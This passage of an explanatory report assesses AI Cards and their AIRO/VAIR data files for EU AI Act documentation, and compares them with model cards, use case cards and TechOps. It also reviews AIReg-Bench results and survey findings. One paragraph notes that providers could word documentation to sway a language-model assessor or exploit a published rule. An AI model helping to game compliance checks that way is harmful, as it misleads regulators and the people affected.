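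### Does formal logic make the information "complete, correct, and verifiable"?

Golpayegani and colleagues write that the data file's basis in formal logic helps ensure that the information is "complete, correct, and verifiable". This is true to a different extent for each of the three qualities.

Software can detect that a file is incomplete if someone has written a rule that lists the required fields. The language makes such rules easy to write, but people have to decide what to require. Golpayegani's catalogue has no full set of these rules because official guidance on the Act was lacking. She also acknowledges in her thesis that AIRO and VAIR cannot be used to produce full technical documentation, in particular because they do not describe the activities and processes in an AI system's life cycle.

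Automated checks are less able to show that the information is correct. A rule can detect a value of the wrong kind, such as a date in the deployer field, but not a false value of the right kind, such as Proctify's misleading capability entry, "facial recognition". Software can also detect contradictions, but only if the ontology defines what counts as one. Many of AIRO's relations are deliberately left open to things of any kind, and not all of its classes are declared mutually exclusive. This makes AIRO flexible, but it means software can reject fewer mistaken statements. Golpayegani notes that the high-risk check relies on a correct description of the system.

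"Verifiable" is accurate in the narrow sense that anyone with the file and the rules can repeat a check and get the same answer. An assessor needs evidence from outside the file, such as test logs, to establish whether bias testing took place and what it found. The file can link to that evidence, which makes it easier to find.

### Could a language model read the documents instead?

Translating technical documentation into triples takes effort, and language models can now read ordinary documents. A provider could reasonably ask why it should do this work when an authority could give the originals to a model.

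In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, including exam proctoring software. Six people with legal training then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with one article of the Act. Three of them rated each excerpt. Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

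That result strongly supports the objection, because the models judged whether measures described in prose were adequate, which none of the SHACL rules or SPARQL queries above can do. However, some models were too generous. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.2 per cent of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 1.7 per cent lower. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less generous but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other metric.

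The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with an agreement score of 0.651, where 1 is perfect. They scored one excerpt about credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the median expert may therefore not have found the right legal answer. The excerpts were also short and synthetic, whereas professionals told the researchers that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators.

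Providers and authorities can combine the two methods. In 2024, Golpayegani and colleagues planned tools that would generate AI Cards from existing text. A language model could do much of that work, with a person checking the triples it produced. Structured data can also support a model's reasoning. Golpayegani and colleagues list a 2026 paper by Baldwin and Ghanavati among the works that reuse AIRO. It covers using knowledge graphs (networks of linked statements, like the one in an AI Card) to help language models reason about compliance with policies.

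A shared vocabulary still offers consistency that prose does not. One provider may write "remote invigilation" and another "exam integrity monitoring". A model will probably match the two phrases, but it has to do so separately for each document and may be inconsistent. If both files use the same VAIR term, an authority can count such systems exactly and repeat the count a year later.

Errors are also easier to trace in a published rule than in a language model. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documentation to get a favourable assessment from a model. Structured files can be manipulated too, and a provider could exploit the printed 6(e) rule by adding an irrelevant purpose. But anyone who reads the rule can find that gap, and one correction would fix it for every file. Working out which phrases sway a language model, or making sure that a new version no longer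 responds to them, is much harder.

These advantages depend on how many providers use the same terms. A data file adds little for a single system that already has clear documentation a model can read. But common terms would let an authority that supervises thousands of systems compare them without interpreting each provider's wording from scratch.

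## How AI Cards compare with other formats and how they have been tested

Providers can choose from several formats for documenting AI, which differ mainly in what they describe. One of the best known is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019. It describes a single machine learning model, including its intended uses, performance and limits. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a highly technical format for AI developers. The paper also says that developers can now generate model cards automatically from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and that this has helped the format spread.

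A model card alone cannot show how risky a system is, because the same model can be used for very different purposes. Hupont and colleagues give the example of an object detector, which a carmaker can use to recognise pedestrians and road signs, and an authority can use to count people at a demonstration. The model card could be identical in both cases, although the people affected and the legal duties might differ.

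### From intended purpose to a whole system

A use case card documents a system's intended purpose so that a reader can judge its risk level under the Act. Isabelle Hupont, who also worked on AI Cards, developed the format with three co-authors. They adapted it from the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard that software engineers have used for over 25 years to draw and describe programs.

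In UML, a use case is something a person does with a system, such as sitting an exam. A use case diagram shows who takes part in each use case and how the use cases are related. The diagrams in use case cards also separate functions that rely on AI from those that do not. A diagram of Proctify would list "detect suspicious behaviour" as an AI function and "contact the student" as a non-AI function.

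The diagram accompanies a written template that covers the context of use, the users and other people affected, the inputs and outputs, and foreseeable misuse. It also records the application area, the type of product and whether the system is a safety component, because the Act's high-risk categories depend on these facts. Hupont and colleagues designed the template with European Commission policy experts and tested it with 11 people who already knew the Act reasonably well.

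Like a use case card, an AI Card describes a system's intended use, but it also describes the system's technology and risks. It does not entirely replace a use case card, because none of its nine sections covers foreseeable misuse.

A provider could use all three formats for one product. AIEduX, the fictional provider of Proctify, could write a use case card early on to find out whether its system is likely to be high-risk. After training the model, it could write a model card with error rates for students with darker skin, and a datasheet, a similar document for a dataset. The AI Card would link to both from its key components section. A university could see on the AI Card that Proctify poses some risk to fundamental rights, and follow the link to the model card for the error rates.

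### A comparison by the format's own author

Golpayegani compares AI Cards with five other formats in her thesis. Besides use case cards, she includes AI Usage Cards, which record how researchers used AI in academic work, and RISKCARDS, which describe the risks of language models. AI Risk Profiles report the risks of an AI use in both a detailed and a short form. The fifth format is the template for AI impact assessment reports from *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024).

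| Format | Technical information | Context of use | Risk management | Considers the AI Act | Summary view | Machine-readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use case cards | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Usage Cards | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Impact assessment report template | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RISKCARDS | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
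| AI Risk Profiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only AI Cards meet all six criteria, but Golpayegani chose the criteria and judged her own format against them. The last two columns correspond to the card's two parts, the visual page and the data file. The table has no column for foreseeable misuse or for a system's benefits, neither of which AI Cards cover. Hupont and colleagues' comparison of eight formats has a similar bias. In it, only their own format, use case cards, covers the type of product and whether the system is a safety component.

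A "yes" also does not show how thoroughly a format covers a topic. AI Cards and the impact assessment template both get a "yes" for risk management, although the template describes risks in detail and the visual card only summarises them. Golpayegani acknowledges this difference and argues that the template provides detail instead of a summary.

Of the other formats, AI Risk Profiles meet the most criteria and lack only a machine-readable version. Golpayegani objects that they rely on long, unstructured text and that their short form covers only risks, mitigations and certifications.

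The impact assessment template is arguably the closer alternative, because it describes a system's use in the same way as an AI Card. Its five sections cover the system's use, its risks, the measures against them, its benefits and the reporting of risks. Bogucka and colleagues took the five concepts in the use section from the AI Card's original intended use section. They also took account of the US standards agency's risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so the template may also suit companies that sell outside the EU.

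Bogucka and colleagues also gave their template a more demanding test than AI Cards received. They filled it in for a real use of an AI system at a large technology company, collecting answers from practitioners and then asking compliance experts to review them. A small group of eight practitioners and five compliance experts evaluated the completed report, with a generic impact assessment as the baseline. By contrast, the worked AI Card describes an invented system, and Golpayegani did not test it against another format.

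### The criticism that AI Cards lack detail

Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, call AI Cards and use case cards valuable but too coarse for a complete understanding of an AI system. They argue that neither format captures the full complexity of a system's components or the technical work done throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. Several of these researchers work at companies including Volkswagen and Zalando.

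TechOps is their alternative, a set of three open-source templates meant to meet the Act's documentation requirements:

- The data template records where a dataset came from, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what biases it may have. It also covers access, storage and deletion.
- The model template covers the training settings, the evaluation metrics and the model's performance.
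- The application template covers the intended use, the limitations and the way people interact with the system.

Each team completes the template for its own work. The application's documentation refers to that of its models and datasets, so nobody has to copy information between files. Lucaj and colleagues treat each version of a document as a permanent record of the system at one point in time. If a student appealed against an alarm from the previous year, the university could ask AIEduX for the records from that date, which would show which model was running and how it had performed in tests.

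Lucaj and colleagues applied the templates to a dataset of skin tones, a neural network that picks out human silhouettes in photos, and a construction-site safety system that uses live video and sensors.

The card is meant to be a summary, and Golpayegani and colleagues deliberately left out organisational processes and the documentation of components. These omissions are reasonable for the visual page, since a student can do little with a full technical file. Lucaj and colleagues also recommend letting readers start with a high-level summary and then open the sections they need.

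The reply is less convincing for the format as a whole. The 2024 paper presents AI Cards as a response to the lack of standards for AI documentation, but a summary can only partly meet that need because the provider still has to write the documentation it summarises. The data file does not yet fill the gap either, since Golpayegani has shown only that it can produce part of the technical documentation the Act requires. A provider that prepared only an AI Card would have no proper record of how it labelled its data or why it changed the threshold for an alarm.

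TechOps and AI Cards could therefore be used together, with the TechOps templates holding the full documentation and the card summarising it. Someone would first have to match the templates' fields to the terms in AIRO, so that software could update the card when the documentation changed.

### The expert consultation and the survey

Besides working with her three co-authors at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), Golpayegani discussed the format with nine of the centre's experts during its development. Their fields included digital policy, cybersecurity, standards and the use of AI in the public sector. She revised the visual page four times in response. Other JRC experts then commented on a draft of the paper, which led to small changes in how it used ISO/IEC standards.

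This process was a good way to find misread provisions and wrong terminology. It couldn't show whether a company would find the card practical, because everyone consulted worked for the same public research body.

Golpayegani then ran an anonymous online survey in three rounds and received 50 responses:

- 23 came from students on a data governance course at Dublin City University. About 30 per cent of them also held notable positions in public bodies, companies or non-governmental organisations.
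- 18 came from members of the ADAPT Centre, the research centre where Golpayegani worked.
- Nine came from people in industry, policy and standards, whom she reached through email, social media and other channels.

Eighty-six per cent of participants rated the visual card useful or very useful for presenting key information about an AI system and its risks. Most also considered the data file at least somewhat useful for automated tools, for a common language about AI risks and for structuring the EU database.

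Participants disagreed about whether the card would help the public. In the first round, four of the 23 students thought it would not, while another participant thought public communication might be its greatest contribution. One person found the cards "very confusing", and another considered them both too simplistic and too busy. A researcher at an EU institution liked the summary but thought the evidence behind each mark on the card mattered most when assessing how well a provider had reduced its risks. *TechOps* makes a similar criticism.

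### What the usability score means

The survey also included the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with ten statements. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five statements are positive, such as "I think the AI Cards framework is easy to use", and five are negative. A positive statement scores the rating minus 1, and a negative statement scores 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the sum of the ten scores by 2.5 gives a total from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage.

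AI Cards had a mean score of 62.95 and a median of 61.25. Golpayegani interprets this as fairly good for a static document with no interactive interface. Both scores are below the average of 68 that UXPA Magazine's *SUStisfied?* reports from more than 5,000 users in almost 500 studies of products such as software, websites and mobile phones.

The students in the first round gave a mean score of 66.30. The overall mean was 62.95, so the other 27 participants must have averaged about 60. Academics and practitioners may have been more critical, but with so few people the difference could also be chance. Golpayegani also made minor changes to the card after the first round, so later participants judged a slightly different design.

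Two statements account for much of the low score. Participants tended to agree that AI stakeholders would need a technical person's support to use the framework (a mean of 3.46) and that they themselves would have to learn a lot first (3.2). If these two had scored as well as the average of the other eight, the total would have been about 68. Participants were fairly positive about the format's consistency and ease of use, so its main problem seems to be how much knowledge it requires. That is a serious drawback for a summary meant partly for people without technical training.

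The comparison with the published average is approximate. People in usability studies normally rate a product they have just used, while Golpayegani's participants rated a document and a data format she had shown them. She also adapted the wording of the statements, so participants had to guess what "AI stakeholders" would want or need when rating some of them.

### What the survey could not test

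Few of the participants were practitioners who would write or check an AI Card at work. Even the students were specialists in data law and AI, so their answers are weak evidence of how well an ordinary exam candidate would understand Proctify's card.

Golpayegani introduced the format to the participants through an explanation and a link to the Proctify example in the survey, and an infographic sent with the invitation. She also held four live sessions, but could not measure their effect because the responses were anonymous. Someone who finds a card on a company's website would not have this help.

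The survey also did not compare AI Cards with another format. The 86 per cent who found the card useful might have said the same about a use case card or a well-written page of text. A stronger test would give each group a different format and ask questions with correct answers, such as whether a student can challenge an alarm.

Survey participants also did not have to fill in a card, because Golpayegani expects software to generate cards by querying the data file. However, someone has to create that file first, and the survey did not test how hard that is. One participant was concerned that developers could easily hide something in the file if nobody audited their claims.

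### Uptake of the ontologies and of the card

There is more evidence on the use of AIRO and VAIR, the two vocabularies behind the data file. In July 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues reviewed 111 works that cited their original papers on the two. Of these, 63 cited the AIRO paper and 58 cited the VAIR paper, including ten that cited both. The review excludes works by Golpayegani but not those by her co-authors, one of whom, Harshvardhan Pandit, co-wrote a paper that it lists as a reuse.

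Most of these works only mention the ontologies. By the authors' count, 22 of the 63 works reuse AIRO and eight of the 58 reuse VAIR, either as data files or as a source of concepts. In 2026, Neumaier, Dam and Kovac drew on both ontologies for AIDoc-AP, a machine-readable format for the technical documentation of AI systems. Its purpose is close to that of AI Cards.

Two industrial research groups have also used the work. IBM Research reused AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks. Nokia Bell Labs mainly adopted the five concepts for describing an AI use, in a series of papers that includes the impact assessment template by Bogucka and colleagues. The series also includes Nokia's own "impact assessment card" from 2025, which uses these concepts.

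These figures do not measure use of the AI Card, because the review did not count citations of the 2024 paper that introduced it. Neither this review nor the section on uptake in Golpayegani's thesis names a provider, regulator or standards body that uses the card. Golpayegani wrote in 2025 that the card's adoption would "need to be assessed over time".

She also suggested that the card could help the Commission design its simplified documentation form for small firms, and that her related catalogue format could support the EU database. She does not report that the Commission has acted on either proposal. Providers have had little reason to adopt the card so far, since the duties for Annex III systems begin only in December 2027. One survey participant thought the card might have to change then, because national authorities could ask for other information.
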